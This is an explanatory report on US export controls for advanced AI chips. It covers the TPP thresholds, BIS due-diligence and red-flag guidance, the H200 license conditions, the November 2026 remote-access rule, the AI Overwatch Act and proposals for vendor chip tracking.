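# US export controls on AI chips and whether vendors such as Nvidia should help enforce them

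## What the chip export controls restrict and how they have changed

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Companies install these processors by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. Both vendors design and sell chips but leave the manufacturing to others. Since October 2022 anyone sending the most powerful chips to China has needed a government license. Some chips have reached China without one, often through companies that had not bought them directly from the vendor. By December 2026 Congress was considering a defense bill that would make businesses help enforce the controls by tracking their chips.

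### The law behind the controls

An export control is a legal limit on sending an item abroad, though not necessarily a ban. Usually the seller applies for a license, which permits a particular transaction, often with conditions. Officials decide whether to grant it based on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill. The act gives the president standing authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. An earlier statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since kept its rules in force under emergency powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and reviews license applications with the Departments of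 Defense, Energy and State.

The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a single foreign country. A company in Malaysia may therefore need a separate license to sell a server to another company there.

Whether an item needs a license depends first on its classification number in the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains, and then on its destination. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Ownership matters as well as the shipping address, so a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing counts as Chinese for many purposes.

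Vendors cannot avoid the controls by moving production abroad. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and US rules cover them through the foreign direct product rule even if they ship straight to China. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls within the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every advanced chip meets this test, because engineers design chips with American software and factories build them with American machines. The version of the rule that now applies to AI chips has worldwide scope, which BIS kept when it rewrote the rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

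### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Using 16-bit operations gives nearly the same result, since the chip performs about half as many per second and each counts double. Nvidia's data sheet also advertises a rate twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the EAR count only the "dense" rate, which excludes that speedup.

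The threshold of 4,800 seems to have been chosen to cover the A100, Nvidia's best chip before the H100. The A100 scores 624 × 8, or 4,992, just above the threshold.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a vendor could make many small chips, each under the limit, and wire them together. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 still needs a license for China if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2.

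Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. Dividing its TPP by the chip's area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of 2.9. Both figures are just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, evidently by design.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
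|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about 4,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

TPP measures how fast a chip does arithmetic but not how quickly it can fetch data from memory, which the last column shows. A model answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching data, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. The H20's TPP therefore understates its usefulness for running models, though not for training them, where arithmetic matters more.

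### From the vendor to the cloud tenant

A chip passes through many hands before anybody uses it, and the vendor deals with only some of them.

Nvidia designs its data center chips and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry or a specialist contractor then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called packaging. Nvidia pays for this work, so it knows where everything is up to this point.

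Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then buy the chips, typically mount eight in a server, and sell the machine. The buyer may be a large cloud company that negotiated directly with Nvidia, or a distributor that sells to a reseller, which sells to the owner of a data center. The owner may use the servers itself or rent them out by the hour, and a tenant who leases a whole cluster may sublet part of it.

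The vendor starts to lose track of the chip at the first of these sales. Nvidia's annual reports distinguish direct customers, who pay Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through others. The company estimates indirect customers' share of its revenue from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Such estimates are good enough to show investors how concentrated the business is, but not to identify which building a given server is in. This hardly matters for the biggest cloud companies, which are well known and have data centers that are hard to hide. It is a problem for smaller buyers at the end of a chain of resellers, who may be two or three sales removed from the last party Nvidia dealt with.

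Tenants, who rent computing power, were outside the rules for years because they never take delivery of the chips. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The November 2026 rule limits this by requiring a license for chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned customers.

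BIS already requires some companies in the middle of the supply chain to make checks. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published in January 2025, foundries and packaging contractors must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090 unless the government has approved or authorized the designer, or they can overcome the presumption in another permitted way. The proposals for vendors would have them check who ended up with a chip, which is harder than checking who ordered it, as foundries do.

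### The course of policy since 2022

The Biden administration announced the first controls on October 7, 2022. Morrison Foerster describes their long-run aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. Originally, a chip needed a license only if it both reached the 4,800 performance threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links but the same arithmetic performance, and sold them to China legally.

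BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, added a performance density test, and extended the license requirement to more country groups, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly out of concern that chips would be re-exported. Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* added controls on high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules aimed at China's ability to make its own advanced chips.

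The most ambitious rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement by tier. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access, while China and the other embargoed countries would have stayed shut out. For most purposes, the more than 120 countries in between would each have faced a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Buyers who met security standards could have obtained more through a special authorization for data centers. The rule also put a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the most advanced models whose developers had not published them.

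The rule was meant to let American chips spread under certain conditions, not simply to block them. In its abstract, BIS paired the new controls with exceptions meant to ease exports to destinations that raised no security concerns. Many governments in the middle tier nevertheless saw the rule mainly as a set of conditions on their access to chips.

The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). One reason BIS gave was that the rule would have hurt diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Kharon, which sells data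 on sanctions and trade risk, read the guidance BIS published with the announcement as a narrower effort aimed at China's access.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. It defined the affected chips by memory and link bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. In July it said it would grant the licenses, a reversal that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip with the H100's arithmetic performance and faster memory, with 25% going to the government.

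These arrangements raised a constitutional problem because Article I, Section 9 forbids Congress to lay any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has read the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge as applied to exporters because the charge was based on the value of the cargo, not on what the government spent on the harbor. A flat percentage of sales looks even more like a tax. The 2018 act raises a separate problem because it forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application.

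Defenders reply that the companies agreed to pay, and that chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China are perhaps not exports "from any State". Neither reply seems especially strong to a lawyer who thinks the government may not sell permission for something it is forbidden to tax. But somebody has to sue, and the companies with the clearest standing had little reason to, because they had just regained a market.

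For the H200, the president instead imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026 on certain advanced chips entering the United States. H200s bound for China must pass through the country because their license conditions include testing there. Taxing imports is an ordinary federal power, so the constitutional argument is weaker than it was in August 2025, but critics can still argue that a duty on goods that enter the country only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax.

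The January 2026 rule on the H200 also set the limit on chip exports to China for most of the year. BIS would consider licenses case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000, within a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 qualified for this review, but Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, did not. The controls still remained on the diplomatic agenda. When President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

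The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months after May 2025, which left companies unsure which parts still applied, particularly where it had restated older guidance. BIS ended this uncertainty with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It removed the country tiers and caps, the special authorization for data centers and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster correctly describe this as a repeal of "most" of the rule, whereas the investment writer Michael Gayed called it a repeal of the "entire" rule in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception that helps companies manufacture chips abroad. It also imposed new license requirements on five countries it considers diversion risks (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and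 Brazil), with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency commits itself both to its old aim of keeping sensitive technology from misuse and to a newer one, "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes." Oddly for a regulator's own press release, it also credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

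US policy has had four aims: denying China computing power, winning concessions from it, raising revenue, and getting the rest of the world to build on American chips. People who disagree about the vendors' role often disagree first about these aims, which call for different kinds of enforcement. If the aim is denial, every smuggled chip is a loss, and it makes sense to spend heavily on catching it. If the government mainly wants revenue, a smuggled H200 is more like lost income. A government that wants Brazil or Malaysia to buy American chips will worry more about how tracking and inspection affect lawful customers.

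### The AI Overwatch provisions

Many members of Congress in both parties want to write denial into law so that a president cannot trade it away. Their main bill is the AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced in December 2025. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* includes an endorsement from Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports". Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), with four other senators on April 30.

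The April text sorts chips into two classes. "Covered" chips start at a TPP of 4,800, with lower tiers for dense chips, as in the 2023 rule. They also include any data center chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. This adds the H20, which fell below every threshold in the 2023 rule but far exceeds the bandwidth threshold. "Restricted" chips start at a TPP of 21,000, which includes Blackwell but not the H200.

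A further clause targets chips designed to fall just under the limits, as the A800, H800 and H20 were. A chip first sold after January 1, 2026 counts as restricted at a TPP of 4,800, and at the lower tiers too, so a vendor could no longer design a new chip to score 20,900 and sell it to China.

BIS would have to refuse every license to export restricted chips to China and other countries of concern. For other chips, it would have to send Congress the application and the proposed license at least 30 days before approval. It would also have to send certifications that the buyer does not and will not support the military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities of such a country, and that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans. The bill would cancel existing licenses, and BIS would have to deny new ones until shortly after the administration had delivered a national AI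 strategy. But the bill would spare "trusted" American companies some license requirements when they keep control of their chips in countries outside Group D:5, which fits the aim of spreading American technology.

The version that went into the Senate's annual defense bill in July was softer in at least one respect. Its ban on Blackwell-class chips would last 18 months, down from two years, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). The senator's own summary, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the act as codifying the president's existing policy. That is fair for Blackwell chips, since the administration was not licensing them for China anyway, but the act would also prevent the administration from reversing that policy for 18 months.

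The defense bill met opposition for reasons that had little to do with chips. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. The chip measures needed one more approval, from Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

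Negotiators released an agreed text of the defense bill on December 8, 2026. Its more than 4,000 pages include the Overwatch provisions, the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) says these measures gained momentum from lawmakers' concern about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months.

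None of this was law as of December 8. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the document as negotiated text that draws on the bill the committee approved in June and the one the House passed in July. The House could vote within days. The Senate would then have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it. Until then, the January 2026 policy remains in effect, under which the government reviews H200 exports case by case and does not allow Blackwell exports unless the administration decides otherwise.

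## How the controls are enforced now and what sellers already owe

The EAR already require sellers of AI chips to help with enforcement, and the defense bill would expand that role. Nearly all of a seller's existing duties come before a chip ships. The seller has to determine whether the chip needs a license, find out who is buying it and why, and stop if something looks wrong. After delivery, checking on the chip is mainly the government's job, and BIS has few people to do it.

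### Classifying the chip and screening the buyer

Sellers classify their own products. Nvidia calculates a chip's TPP and performance density and assigns the classification number, and a server maker does the same for the machine it builds around the chip. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling. Classification is the easiest step to get right because the inputs are on the data sheet.

The exporter, the company that sends the item to the foreign customer, checks every party to the sale against the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury Departments. The most important of these for chips is the Entity List, kept by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It names foreign companies, institutions and people that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A seller generally needs a license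 to send a listed party anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including goods that anybody else could buy freely, and BIS often presumes that it will refuse the license. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote on whom to list, and they don't have to show that a company broke the law.

A company on the Entity List can easily get around it by setting up another company under a new name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least half. It suspended the change six weeks later, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was to last from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 unless BIS extended it, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Even if the ownership rule were in force, it would miss a shell company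 that a friend or a hired director owns on paper.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by writing to it. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters because several sections of the EAR require a license once BIS has informed a company that it needs one. Nvidia received a letter in August 2022 requiring a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before the public rule, and another in April 2025 restricting the H20. The letters are fast, and BIS does not publish them. They bind only the recipient, so a competitor may keep selling a similar product until it receives its own letter.

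### What counts as knowledge

Some violations do not depend on what the seller knew. BIS can fine a company that ships an H100 to Beijing without a license, even if a clerk made an honest mistake. Other requirements, including the restrictions on military uses and most of the November 2026 rule, apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the use or user in question.

Under these rules, "knowledge" includes both what a company actually knows and its awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. BIS calls deliberate avoidance "self-blinding" and forbids it, so a sales manager who tells staff not to ask where the servers are going does not protect the company.

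A company that knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur may not sell, finance, store, transport or service the item involved. A vendor that knows a particular server was smuggled therefore may not repair it.

Sellers have a narrow duty to investigate. Under BIS's standing "Know Your Customer" guidance, they should look for red flags and inquire when they find one. If there are none, and no specific rule requires more, a seller may rely on what its customer says without verifying it. This matters for Nvidia because its direct customers are mostly large, well-known server makers that raise few red flags. Suspicious buyers usually appear further down the chain, where someone else is the seller.

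A vendor that tracks where its chips end up would also create evidence of what it knew. Each odd result could be a red flag that obliges the vendor to inquire, and perhaps to stop servicing the chip. The ban on self-blinding reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, but it is hard to accuse a company of willful avoidance merely because it never built a tracking system.

### The red flags for AI chips

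On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven red flags for chip smuggling. Several concern the buyer. It may never have received advanced chips before October 2022, or its purchases may have risen sharply afterward. It may have almost no online presence, or an English website that differs suspiciously from the one in its own language. Its address may be residential, though the order is too big for personal use, or it may share an address with a party on a government list. Other red flags concern the destination. The seller may not know where the chips will be installed, or the named recipient may be a freight forwarder or a virtual office. Another red flag is a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

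Some of these signs are much more useful to a seller than others. A customer with no purchases before October 2022 could be a smuggler's shell company, but much of the AI industry also fits that description, because many data center companies started in the rush after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best of the eleven signs is probably a data center's inability to affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. Two thousand H100s in servers need roughly three megawatts, which is more than an office suite in Singapore can supply.

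BIS also recommends seven kinds of due diligence, chiefly for new customers and cloud providers outside a group of close US partners. Sellers should look up when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, ask whether its business fits the order, tell it about the export rules, and get a signed certification naming the end user and the use. They should also get a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the building can run the equipment. BIS suggests that suppliers visit the site or hire independent auditors to confirm these statements. It calls for additional scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, roughly 7,000 H100s.

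None of this is binding in the way a regulation is, and a seller may decide against site visits. But ignoring a published red flag is risky, because it is harder to argue later that the sign meant nothing. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reads the May 2025 documents as preparation for cases that rest on an awareness of high probability. That seems right, because there is rarely proof that a reseller knew its chips would end up in Shenzhen, but its own files may show that it shipped $50 million of servers to an address that was only a mailbox.

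### Licenses, shipment and end-use checks

If the sale needs a license, the exporter, which may be the vendor, a server maker or a reseller, applies to BIS online. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State normally have 30 days to recommend a decision, and disagreements go to more senior officials. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions on matters such as resale, who may use the item and what the buyer must report. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, examined this process and advised BIS to consult the other departments before changing or removing conditions, so that licensing decisions fully reflect national security risks.

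When a company ships goods from the United States, it files a declaration that identifies the goods, their value, the recipient and any license. Customs officers can hold the cargo and BIS agents can inspect it. This system is less useful for AI chips than for most American goods, because many chips travel from a factory in Taiwan to a server plant and then to a data center without entering the United States. Shipments between foreign countries are subject to the EAR but do not require a US export declaration, so BIS often has no record of its own for them.

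US officials also carry out end-use checks, visiting the buyer before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. BIS stations export control officers abroad to do this, with help from other embassy staff. It had 12 officers in June 2025, when BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee that he wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). These officers cover the whole world and every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If a foreign government or company prevents a check, BIS can restrict the company's purchases and eventually put it on the Entity List.

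### Investigation and penalties

BIS has its own criminal investigators, who work with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) described the agency as responsible for both civil and criminal enforcement. BIS can bring civil cases itself before an administrative law judge, but it cannot prosecute crimes. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which has to prove that the defendant acted willfully.

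Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474 (adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI chips, the greater amount is nearly always twice the transaction value, because that applies to any sale above $187,237, and a single server with eight H100s has typically cost more than that. An unlicensed sale worth $100 million could bring a civil penalty of $200 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export or to receive US exports, which might well be worse for a server maker than the fine.

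A company that finds its own violation can reduce the penalty by disclosing it before the government learns of it. Under the penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the base penalty for a non-egregious violation involving a $10 million shipment is up to $5 million if the company disclosed it and up to $10 million if it did not. For an egregious violation, those limits rise to $10 million and $20 million. BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A company worried about criminal charges has to approach the Justice Department separately. These rules encourage companies to report the violations they find, but a vendor that cannot see where its chips go after the first customer will not find many.

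Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic". That is too strong for the whole period, because in 2023 BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. But such cases were infrequent, and Seagate was an established company that could pay. Fines work poorly against a reseller that dissolves after two shipments, however high the maximum penalty.

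### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law, up from $191 million the year before. BIS (2025) had requested $303 million and 830 positions, including $106 million and 226 positions to expand enforcement at home and abroad. The $235 million is less than Nvidia's average daily revenue, and it pays for licensing, rule-writing and investigations for every product BIS controls.

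For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, BIS asked for $450 million, nearly twice as much, and 1,077 positions. About $255 million of that would go to export enforcement. Torres Trade Law reports that the plan includes nearly 290 more agents and 40 more export control officers abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* adds that 57 further positions would be for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 for engineers who would help decide license questions and testify in criminal trials. The engineers may have an outsized effect, because a case can depend on whether the jury understands what is inside a server.

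Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). One penalty the size of Seagate's would cover the whole $215 million increase. But BIS does not impose penalties that large every year, and a good agent may do more by stopping a shipment, which brings in no money. Even with 40 more officers abroad, BIS would have only a few dozen people to visit buyers worldwide, which is much of the reason for asking vendors to help.

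### The conditions on H200 sales to China

The January 2026 policy on the H200 is the most developed example of the duties BIS already places on chip sellers. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To qualify, the license applicant must supply the certifications and evidence set out in nine paragraphs of BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

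Three of these protect American customers' supply of chips more than national security. The applicant must report the chip's specifications and how many units it has shipped for use in the United States. It must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same chip for use in the United States since it went on sale. If Americans had received a million H200s, the limit for China and Macau combined would be 500,000.

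The remaining conditions deal with who will use the chips:

- The chips may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and no such user or party on the Entity List may get remote access to them.
- The applicant must obtain the buyer's customer-screening procedures and give them to BIS.
- It must list the intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is.
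- If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its tenants will pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission, or give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on them.
- It must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before it leaves.

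The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, but the test does not show where they go afterward.

The policy shows that BIS is willing, at least on paper, to hold a seller responsible for its buyer's cloud tenants, but much of the evidence comes from the buyer. The applicant collects the Chinese company's screening procedures, its customer list and a description of its physical security, and where necessary may verify the conditions on cloud tenants through the buyer. BIS promises to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The policy's nine paragraphs do not require the seller to visit the data center or later confirm that the chips are still there,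 although BIS could add such a condition to an individual license. The agency expected only about 100 more applications a year, few enough to examine each with some care.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS presumptively denies the license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed in June that such buyers need a license anywhere outside the United States, a requirement that predates the AI Diffusion Rule and survived its suspension. Until November, the subsidiary could usually rent the chips from a neighboring company instead.

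### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if it has knowledge that the chip is for a data center that will supply "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption against selling the chips to the same companies.

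"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center could supply 757 H100s to Chinese-owned customers without crossing the threshold, but the 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656. It would also take 758 H200s to cross the threshold, or 334 B200s at about 36,000 TPP each. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks would exceed it.

A cluster of 757 H100s draws about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which the 2025 guidance called for additional scrutiny, but it could still train a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so 757 H100s could do that job in about five months. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take more than four years, which is too long to be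 practical in this field. Because TPP measures the rate of computing and not the total, renting 700 chips for a year stays under the limit, while renting 800 for a week exceeds it.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the count includes "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator runs 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta together, they count as 800. Two unconnected operators that each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company appear to stay below the threshold, unless the customer's use of both sites links them.

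A seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a Japanese-owned cloud company in Japan, a destination that does not itself trigger a license requirement. If the server maker knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the buyer will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license before shipping. If it has no sign of this, it may ship without one. If the cloud company signs a Chinese tenant for 1,000 chips six months later, that change of use counts as a new transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a license. The new deal does not change what the server maker knew when it sold the chips, but the server maker must not help with a violation it learns about later.

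BIS expects sellers to check customers even when they see no red flags. According to the rule's summary, chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership by parties in the embargoed countries. This partly departs from the traditional position that a seller who sees no red flags may take a customer's word. The data center operator still knows more than the seller about who uses the chips, since it signs the rental contracts, and it will do most of the continuing checks.

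In the five countries that BIS considers diversion risks, including Malaysia and Singapore, any sale of advanced chips now needs a license, regardless of who the data center's tenants will be. Sales are exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption comes with a reporting duty, which Morrison Foerster says falls on the exporter, reexporter or party making the transfer. An American cloud company can keep building in Johor without a license for each shipment, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

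Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets Chinese internet companies such as ByteDance, which built TikTok, keep the computers behind their foreign apps. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exception needs a way to tell which its tenant is doing.

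Data centers that were already supplying Chinese-owned customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mistakenly gave the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

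This narrows BIS's position from 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export. The narrowing began in May 2025, when BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that supplying chips to a cloud company might require a license if the supplier knew that the company would train models for Chinese parties and that those models would serve weapons programs or military intelligence. Few sellers would know that much about a cloud customer's model. Under the 2026 rule, the model's purpose hardly matters, except for recommender systems, and a seller needs to know only who the computing is for and how much of it there is.

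The BIS rule on remote access regulates the movement of the physical chip, or a change in its use within a foreign country, according to what the chip will be used for. It does not declare that a rental is an export, so Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn the old position. A Chinese company renting H100s in Virginia therefore seems to remain outside section 744.24, because those chips never leave the United States.

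## What chip vendors would have to do under the proposals

A vendor that sells chips to a well-known server maker has few duties after the chips ship. Two proposals would add more. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule under which exporters would have monitored small installations abroad, but it withdrew the draft in March. Congress has been working since May 2025 on the Chip Security Act, which would make Commerce require a way to check that exported chips have not ended up in China or another embargoed country. The defense bill that negotiators released on December 8, 2026 includes tracking requirements from the act.

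### The Commerce draft of March 2026

When the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a simpler replacement. BIS sent a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported the terms on March 5, after seeing a document that set them out. Companies would have had to seek permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). That included sales to close allies, which the AI Diffusion Rule had largely exempted.

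The conditions grew with the size of the installation, counted in GB300s, which are among Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chips:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** the exporter might still need a license. It could avoid one by monitoring the chips, if the buyer also agreed to use software that stops them from linking with others into a cluster.
- **Up to 100,000:** the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government, as Saudi Arabia had already done to obtain advanced chips.
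- **Up to 200,000:** US export control officials might also visit the site.
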